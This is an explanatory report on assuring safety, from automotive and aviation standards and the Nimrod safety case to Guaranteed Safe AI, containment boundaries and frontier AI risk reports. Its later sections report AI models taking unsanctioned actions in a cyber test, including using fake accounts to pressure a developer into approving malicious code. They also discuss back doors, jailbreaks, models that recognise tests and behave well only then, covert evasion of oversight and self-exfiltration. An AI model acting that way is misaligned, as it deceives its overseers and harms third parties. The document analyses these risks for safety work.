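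Bloomfield and Rushby separate what engineers measured from what they want to conclude. Their example is a wartime study of damaged American aircraft, which had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The data came only from aircraft that had returned, so the holes showed where an aircraft could be hit and survive, and the higher figure for the fuselage did not mean that it needed more armour. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended armour where there were no holes.

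A good piece of evidence $E$ should be much more likely if the claim $C$ is true than if it is false. One measure of its weight, from the codebreaker I. J. Good, is

$$\log_{10}\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}.$$

Suppose the claim is that the car brakes safely in rain. The probability that it passes every test on dry roads might be 0.95 whether or not the claim is true, so passing them has a weight of log 1, or zero. The probability that it passes every test on wet roads might be 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, so passing those has a weight of log 9, or about 0.95.

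The same reasoning favours varied evidence. After one set of evidence $E_1$, a second set $E_2$ multiplies confidence in the claim by

$$\frac{P(E_2 \mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)}.$$

Suppose an assessor is 60% confident in a safety claim after a clean batch of simulations. If the assessor gives another clean batch a 98% probability, and 100% if the claim is true, seeing one raises confidence only to 61%. A clean series of physical tests on wet roads is less predictable. If the assessor gives it a 70% probability, and 95% if the claim is true, seeing it raises confidence to 81%.

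These probabilities are judgements, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough ratings such as "low" and "high" instead of numbers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Bloomfield and Rushby leave practitioners to choose how much weight is enough. Calculating one confidence figure for a whole case is harder still. According to Rushby (2017), two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, examined 12 proposals for doing this and cast doubt on many of them.

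#### From the case to the prior

Confidence in an assurance case can serve as the prior for conservative Bayesian inference. Bloomfield and Rushby report that assessors who start with 95% confidence that a system has no critical faults can, after $n$ hours without a failure, expect about another $10n$. Without that confidence, they would have only an even chance of another $n$.

This is still far short of a billion hours, but a new aircraft doesn't need that much assurance on its first day. Regulators need enough assurance to cover the first few aircraft for the first few months, and the record from those flights then helps justify a larger fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that around 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to begin.

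Justifying 95% confidence in a learned component is much harder. Engineers can sometimes argue that a short conventional program has no critical faults, but Bensalem and colleagues consider this unlikely for any machine learning model used on a real problem, because its failures are too easy to find. This strengthens the case for Zhao and colleagues' proposal to base the prior on a verified safety subsystem.

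### What the standards require

#### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. Developers have to follow a set process and, as Salako and Muhammad point out, produce evidence for individual software components, including their safety requirements and tests. At the highest integrity level, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is below $10^{-8}$ per hour, but there is no equivalent figure for software. The 2018 edition is current, and ISO is preparing a third. The vocabulary, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, was a working draft in March 2026.

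A neural network can miss a pedestrian even when all the hardware and code work as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers this kind of hazard. It offers a "general argument framework" and guidance on design and testing. Developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A second edition was a working draft in July 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the most specific document on learned components in cars. Its introduction acknowledges that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses and changes so fast. It asks developers to write an assurance argument for each project. It gives guidance on training data, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments, re-evaluating the argument during operation,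 and reapproving a system after retraining. It leaves hazard analysis to the other two standards.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full international standard needs. ISO already lists it as due for revision. Two carmakers could both follow it while using different failure rates and different evidence, so a buyer learns little from conformity alone about which car is safer.

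UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, applies to autonomous products in general, and its third edition (2023) added self-driving trucks. It requires a safety case in which evidence and reasoning support every claim. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of an approach that sets high-level objectives without prescribing how developers meet them.

#### Aircraft

DO-178C is the main guidance for conventional aviation software. It lists 71 objectives for the most critical software, such as making each requirement accurate and unambiguous, and 26 for the least critical level that Rushby lists. Developers show that they met the objectives, but the guidance does not document why meeting them makes the software safe enough.

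DO-178C suits software that engineers write from detailed requirements. A network's most detailed specification is its training data, which cannot include every possible image. Code coverage, the share of a program that the tests have executed, also means little for a network. A test with one image may execute almost all of the code, since the network performs largely the same multiplications and additions on every input.

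Aviation regulators have begun to fill this gap. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning adds objectives for data and training, which the agency calls "learning assurance". The paper is non-binding guidance and covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap sets out principles and plans for AI safety assurance, but does not give a method for getting a learned component approved.

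| Document | What it asks for | Numerical target | What it accepts for the learned part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A process, documented in a safety case | For random hardware failures | The same kinds of evidence as for other software |
| ISO 21448 | A process and an argument | Chosen by the developer | Analysis and tests showing that the remaining risk is reasonable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An argument for each project | Chosen and justified by the developer | Evidence about data, training, testing and operation |
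| UL 4600 | An argument | No fixed target | Any evidence that adequately supports the claims |
| DO-178C | Process objectives and evidence | None for software | No special provision |
| European concept paper | Process objectives and evidence | No general failure rate | Evidence about data, training and the trained model |
| US aviation roadmap | Nothing yet; it is a plan | None | Not settled |
| US automatic braking rule | A test result | No contact in any required test | Any design that passes |

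Only the braking rule has a fixed pass mark for the whole vehicle, but a few track runs cannot establish a low failure rate, as the earlier calculation showed. The standards that require an argument allow much more evidence, but the developer chooses most thresholds. None of these documents requires a full end-to-end claim that the system meets its requirements with a fixed probability and confidence.

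### How far learned components fall short

The National Academies concluded in 2025 that current machine learning components do not meet safety-critical standards, because they rely on statistical assumptions that "discount rare events". Training normally minimises the average error, so a network can perform poorly in rare conditions and still score well. The report recommends dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, setting an accuracy target for each, and collecting enough data to meet it. More dangerous scenarios would have stricter targets.

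Testers also have to check that a network gives the right answer for the right reason. The report mentions a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. Changing the background of test images can expose this kind of shortcut.

Some assumptions cannot be checked before a system is deployed, including whether the unfamiliar objects in a detector's tests resemble the ones the car will meet. The check that a car is within its operating conditions may also depend on a camera and a network that make mistakes. The National Academies therefore want developers to keep collecting new cases after deployment and retraining the system. Each retrained network would need its own evidence.

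Verifying accuracy in every scenario, as recommended, would take a lot of testing. With 1,000 scenarios, showing a failure rate below 0.1% in each at 95% confidence takes about 3 million test runs without a failure.

### Nimrod and the criticism of safety cases

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, because leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before.

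Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. According to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, yet "missed the key dangers". Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But that record was a poor guide because the aircraft were by then ageing, had growing maintenance problems and were flying more often in war zones.

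In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave says that the manufacturer wrote the case without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, few of whom knew the case existed. About 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been closed off or properly mitigated when officials signed off the case during a PowerPoint session. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel could meet hot pipes.

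He found similar problems in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote long documents that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Witnesses at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already criticised railway safety cases on much the same grounds.

Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret ambiguous results in its favour. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), a guide to writing them, accepts that this risk increases when developers write the case after the design is finished. At that point, a serious defeater could require an expensive redesign.

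#### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases are effective. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the evidence as poor in *Safety Cases*. The main review relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own methods. Other reports describe successful projects but are little more than detailed anecdotes. The finding is more credible because Habli and colleagues work at York, where much of the method originated.

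They point out that most safety activities have the same problem. A company cannot easily build the same nuclear plant twice, once with a safety case and once without, and wait for accidents. They want researchers to compare safety cases with other uses of the same money, such as writing detailed rules for one industry. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern, but reject the claim that developers write safety cases only at the end.

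Defenders also dispute how much Nimrod proves. Wilkinson, in a review of Leveson's paper on the US Chemical Safety Board's website, argues that her criticism is unsubstantiated and that published data from the North Sea, where oil and gas installations need safety cases, do not support it. He also thinks the paper gives too much space to Nimrod. He is right that one disaster does not show how often safety cases fail. But other rules, equipment and working practices also affect safety in the North Sea, so a good record there would not by itself show that safety cases caused it.

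Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended keeping them but renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and giving operators and maintenance crews a major role. He also agreed with two York researchers that the claim in a case should be "the risks are controlled", not "the system is safe". The new name alone would have changed little, but involving the maintenance crews would have brought in people who knew how the aircraft were really used.

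### Independent review and self-certification

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve each model before sale, but it can test cars afterwards and order recalls. In the European Union, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Habli and colleagues note that in Britain, new systems in defence, nuclear power and rail need a safety case before approval.

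Self-certification works best when the requirement is a test that others can repeat. If a carmaker says that its car stops without contact at 80 km/h, NHTSA can buy the car and test it. An assurance case is harder to check from outside. If the carmaker has underestimated how often it rains, the car may still pass every test in the case, and the mistake may show only after crashes. Independent review is therefore more useful when the developer has chosen the environment model and the thresholds.

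Independence can also exist inside a company. DO-178C requires it for 33 of the 71 objectives at the highest level, where someone other than the author must check the work. The National Academies recommend a separate verification team that specifies and collects its own test data. They also suggest that several teams write the requirements independently and compare their versions. Agreement is a good sign, though teams with the same training may overlook the same hazard.

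An independent review does not guarantee that a safety case is sound. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent reviewer of the Nimrod safety case, according to an extract from the inquiry's report published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A railway expert at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Bloomfield and Rushby do not expect assessors to rebuild a case, but say assessors may commission their own analyses. For the braking car, a reviewer who chose 30 wet roads and ran new paired tests on them could find a problem that another audit of the carmaker's documents would miss.

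## How far the approach reaches general-purpose AI

A safety claim about a general-purpose language model needs the same five slots as before, but the environment and the property are much harder to fill in. A reviewer can pick 30 wet roads for the braking car because everyone agrees on what the car should do there. A general-purpose model has no fixed task. One copy may be correcting an essay while another advises a patient about medicines. A model working as an agent also sends commands (tool calls) to software that can run programs, send emails or spend money.

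Engineers can list the streets and weather the car will encounter, but nobody can list everything that people will type into a general-purpose model, and some of those people are trying to make it fail. Suppose one message in a billion gets a model to explain how to build a weapon, and users send 100 million messages a day. If the messages were random, this would happen about once every ten days. But if someone finds such a message and publishes it, thousands of people can send it the same afternoon, and the failure rate on ordinary messages no longer describes the risk.

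Harm is also hard to define when the system's output is advice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so a formula for harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about whether borderline advice is harmful.

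### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless want advanced AI systems to carry quantitative safety guarantees. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically what would happen after each output of the AI system. It takes the place of the environment model $E$.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. It takes the place of $\varphi$.
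- A verifier establishes how reliably the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that others can check.

By their definition, a system is guaranteed safe if these components produce a quantitative guarantee for it and meet three criteria:

1. The specification encodes how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier guarantees that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or a result that becomes exact as computing time increases.
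3. The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it errs on the side of including too many possibilities.

When engineers have several world models and no grounds for assigning probabilities to them, the guarantee has to hold for all of them. In the notation used for the car, a bound of this kind is

$$\min_{W \in \mathcal{W}} P_{\tau \sim (M,W)}(\tau \models \varphi) \ge p,$$

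where $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of world models. If a system succeeds in 99.99% of runs under one model and 99.7% under another, the most it can claim is 99.7%.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide:

| Component | Low level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | A specification that holds in every possible world, so no model is needed |
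| Specification (0–7) | Human judges' intuitions | A logical formula that relies on trained networks to recognise some concepts | A complete statement of everything people want |
| Verifier (0–10) | Improvised tests | An automated search for failures | A proved bound on the failure probability, short enough for people to check |

The braking car's minimum gap is a hand-written specification for one limited property, which puts it at level 3 on their scale. For a strong guarantee, they require a verifier at level 8 or above, where engineers at least know how much of the space of possibilities remains unchecked.

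The verifier can check each output, such as a plan or a piece of code, before anything acts on it, without analysing the network that produced it. A shield checks a car's commands in much the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a runtime monitor and a trustworthy backup system, as in the Simplex architecture.

### The argument against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests can support a quantitative claim. For example, they conclude that a car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene probably fails less than once per million miles under the same conditions. (At 95% confidence, the upper limit on its failure rate would be three per million miles.) They doubt that such reasoning is strong enough for powerful AI.

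Testers miss some dangerous behaviour. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a back door, a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, and testers who don't know the trigger may have no practical way to find it. Once a system is in use, attackers may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers should assume that distribution shift will occur. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then.

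They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But bridge builders could measure loads and the strength of steel, and nobody has comparable measurements for an AI's persuasion or bad advice.

Most of these criticisms apply to world models too. If no tester thought of an attack, the people who wrote the world model may have missed it too. The advantages of a world model are that a proof covers every case in it, and that its assumptions are explicit, so a regulator can challenge them.

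### Objections and replies

#### Modelling the world

One objection is that the world is too complex and chaotic for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

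For an agent that takes 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in 1,000 per step gives a guarantee of only 37%. A 99% guarantee requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. The formula is sound, but long tasks need an extremely accurate model.

They also argue that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires the world to be predictable enough for sufficiently accurate models to exist. But to carry out a harmful plan, an AI system has to predict only that plan's results, whereas a verifier has to rule out harm from every plan it approves. The system's predictions may also be encoded in a network that nobody can audit.

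Their third reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers to rely on tests alone, but it does not show that a useful guarantee is achievable.

#### Defining harm

Engineers can replace "harm" with something measurable, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the measure may stop matching actual harm once a capable system optimises for it. This is known as Goodhart's law. For example, if the specification is "few users report an injury", a system could satisfy it by discouraging reports.

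They suggest defining harm separately for each use. A medical research system, for example, could have a limit on how dangerous its molecules may be. Engineers could also specify the behaviour of the whole system, as they do for cars because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. For broader ideas of harm, they discuss learning the specification from human judgements. But many different specifications can fit the same judgements, and the learned one is usually another network that people can't interpret. The safety claim would have to account for that network's errors in the same way as it does for a camera's.

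They add that most other approaches also have to state what an AI system should aim for. They also say that better AI will help people write specifications, for instance by finding cases where two drafts conflict. Existing models can already do some of this, but people would still have to check the results, as they do when language models write temporal logic formulas.

#### Proofs about matter and people

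The most ambitious world models would be simplifications of the laws of physics, proved to be sound. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics could not show whether a molecule is toxic without measured facts about human cells. They also note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose building up from simple verified parts, such as sensors and memory chips designed to reveal tampering.

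People are harder to model than hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues propose describing each person by a set of possible behaviours, without assigning them probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. As with modelling other drivers, it is hard to choose the right set. If it includes everything a reader might do with a piece of advice, almost no useful advice will meet the safety requirement.

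The approach therefore seems most promising for systems that can affect the world only through a few physical channels. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, list a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens among their near-term goals. The approach seems least promising for chatbots, because nearly all their effects depend on how people respond.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

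The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed this idea with £59 million and made Dalrymple programme director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed the machine learning. It had planned to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months on proposals, then award £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected, that many of the abilities the programme needed would probably arrive without ARIA's money, and that ARIA would therefore more likely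 than not have chosen none of the teams. ARIA decided instead to expand its mathematical tools to cover software and hardware in general as well as the control of physical systems.

The programme changed a second time in May 2026. Ammann, by then the programme director, confirms in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million went to the tools, and judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA had planned for a third part of the programme to build products around the gatekeeper for uses such as energy networks and clinical trials, but that part now funds wider applications of the tools.

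Better models make proofs easier to produce, so the decision to stop funding specialised models makes sense. But the two changes together alter what the programme can show about AI. The original gatekeeper would have limited what a powerful AI system could do. The new programme uses AI to build secure software, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between systems such as power grids. The firewall would make a grid harder for people or AI systems to attack, but it would not guarantee how an AI system behaves elsewhere.

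On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs that hold under stated assumptions about what attackers can do. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each verified system. This testing is useful because the proofs cover only the attacks that those assumptions describe.

### Limits on an agent's actions

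Some properties of agents are narrow enough to state and check now. Suppose a company lets an agent read its files and send emails, but does not want files to leave the company. The rule is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{agent sends a file to address } a \rightarrow a \in \text{Staff}\big).$$

A short conventional program between the agent and the mail system can check every tool call and block those that break the rule. If engineers prove that this program is correct and that the agent has no other way to send files, the property holds whatever the model outputs.

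The guarantee is strong but narrow. Because the rule covers only files, the agent could still copy a secret into the text of an email. It could also send the wrong file to a colleague, delete a file, or carry out a harmful sequence of individually permitted actions. A ban on all outside messages would prevent more harms but make the agent less useful.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows what can happen without an enforced boundary. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses for its public models. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.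 XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

Nine failures in 43 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 34% (Clopper-Pearson, 95% confidence). But this kind of failure can be prevented without knowing its rate. If the test network had been properly cut off from the internet, the model could not have reached the developer, whatever its tendencies. AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

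#### OpenAI's containment system

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, now uses a boundary of this kind during training. It paused work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the new arrangements. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In signal temporal logic, with time in seconds, that is

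$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{halt ordered} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,35]}\,\text{output stopped}\big).$$

Engineers can test this property as often as they like without defining harm. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone orders a halt. Suppose a monitor takes ten minutes to raise the alarm, and the job runs 1,000 copies of a model that each issue one command a second. The copies could issue up to 635,000 commands before they stop, and the halt would not undo any of them.

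The property also doesn't cover harmful work that looks normal. If a model writes subtly flawed code and staff install it, nobody orders a halt. Attacking the containment with strong models is a good way to find weaknesses, but as with any search for failures, a failed attack does not put an upper limit on the chance of escape. Many products also need internet access, so OpenAI cannot keep the same boundary for them after release.

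#### Verified code

When the output is a program, engineers can verify the program instead of the model that wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues give translation from C to Rust, a language designed to prevent common memory errors, as one example. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to be free of listed kinds of security weakness. A proof would cover every permitted input, however unreliable the model is. The new program would still contain any mistake in the old one that falls outside the listed weaknesses.

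The need for such proofs is growing because people cannot read code as fast as AI produces it. Ammann cites a trial in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Testing code is faster than reading it, but a model can write code that passes the tests and fails elsewhere. Dalrymple points out in ARIA's interview that a proof checker is much harder to game. People still have to examine the specification, and the revised ARIA programme is also funding tools to help them.

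### Safety cases for frontier models

No permission rule covers everything a frontier model might do, so laboratories have begun to write broader arguments that resemble assurance cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects them to be harder to make rigorous than those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

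By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. These are sensible points for a safety case because the company can still hold the model back. But outsiders can judge the arguments only if OpenAI publishes them. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including some on loss of control.

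#### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic has published more detailed arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". The rating in the previous report was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

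Here is that claim in the five slots used for the car:

| Slot | Anthropic's claim |
|---|---|
| System | Mainly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, as of 15 July 2026 |
| Environment | Use inside Anthropic and by outside customers |
| Property | No catastrophic harm from misalignment, for example through sabotaged safety research, hidden back doors or a model that copies itself out of the company |
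| Probability | The risk is "low" |
| Confidence | Verbal ratings of the supporting claims, such as "somewhat likely" and "very unlikely" |

Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. It argues that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across many situations. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with models deliberately trained to misbehave, and an alignment assessment of the new models. Anthropic also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop most kinds of misaligned behaviour before they caused a catastrophe.

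Much of this depends on the first of the eight claims, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If a model cannot hide misbehaviour, finding none in earlier models, in assessments or in monitored use is good evidence that there is little to find. If it can, all three kinds of evidence could be wrong for the same reason.

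#### Why METR was not satisfied

Three researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

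A conclusion can be right even when the evidence for it is poor. A car that has never gone faster than walking pace may well be safe for now, but its clean record is weak evidence that its brakes work. An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also stops applying as models improve. The July rating therefore gives little support to a similar claim about a more capable successor. To make that claim, Anthropic would need better evidence about alignment or safeguards.

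Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Giving evaluators more access does not always give the public more to check. METR's researchers later saw extensive private data when assessing a separate question, how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk had been low but suggests that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold,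 and readers have to take much of that judgement on trust.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that plans for outsiders to "verify" and "audit" AI companies' claims about risk are premature. Companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A carmaker's claim that its cars keep a gap of 5 metres in 98.8% of runs can turn out to be wrong, but it is much less clear what observation, short of a catastrophe, would show that a claim of "low" risk was wrong.

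### When a model can recognise a test

Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". A model is evaluation-aware if it can tell, or suspects, that it is being tested. A language model can recognise an artificial situation and change its behaviour as a result. Simulators can also mislead engineers about cars, but a car's network does not drive more carefully because it recognises that the road is simulated.

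Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 1% of the runs it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. It recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real runs for tests. The failure rate is then 0.1% in testing and 0.9% in use. More tests would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.1% rate in testing.

Awareness also reduces how much an evaluator can learn from a clean result. Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident that a model has no tendency to take forbidden actions. If it does have the tendency, it acts on it in 5% of the runs it treats as real. The model then passes 100 independent tests:

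| Share of tests that a flawed model would recognise | Chance that it passes all 100 | Evaluator's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 61% | 94% |
| All | 100% | 90% |

In the last row, the evaluator has learned nothing from the tests. In practice, the evaluator does not know which row applies, because a flawed model might also hide its suspicion.

Engineers can measure the gap between simulation and reality for cars with paired tests on real roads. This gap is much harder to measure for general-purpose AI, because giving a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe is too dangerous, and the model might recognise a harmless imitation as a test. Developers can monitor real use instead, but they learn only about misbehaviour that the monitors detect, which is one reason METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring matter.

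Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model might take a reckless action in a test because it assumes that nobody can get hurt, and avoid the same action in real use. But it could still cause harm if it mistakes a real situation for a test.

XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and that newer models behaved better. The two organizations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. Users should see the improvement too if it came from training, but it may disappear once the model is in use if it came from awareness. Better scores on the same tests would not show which explanation is right.
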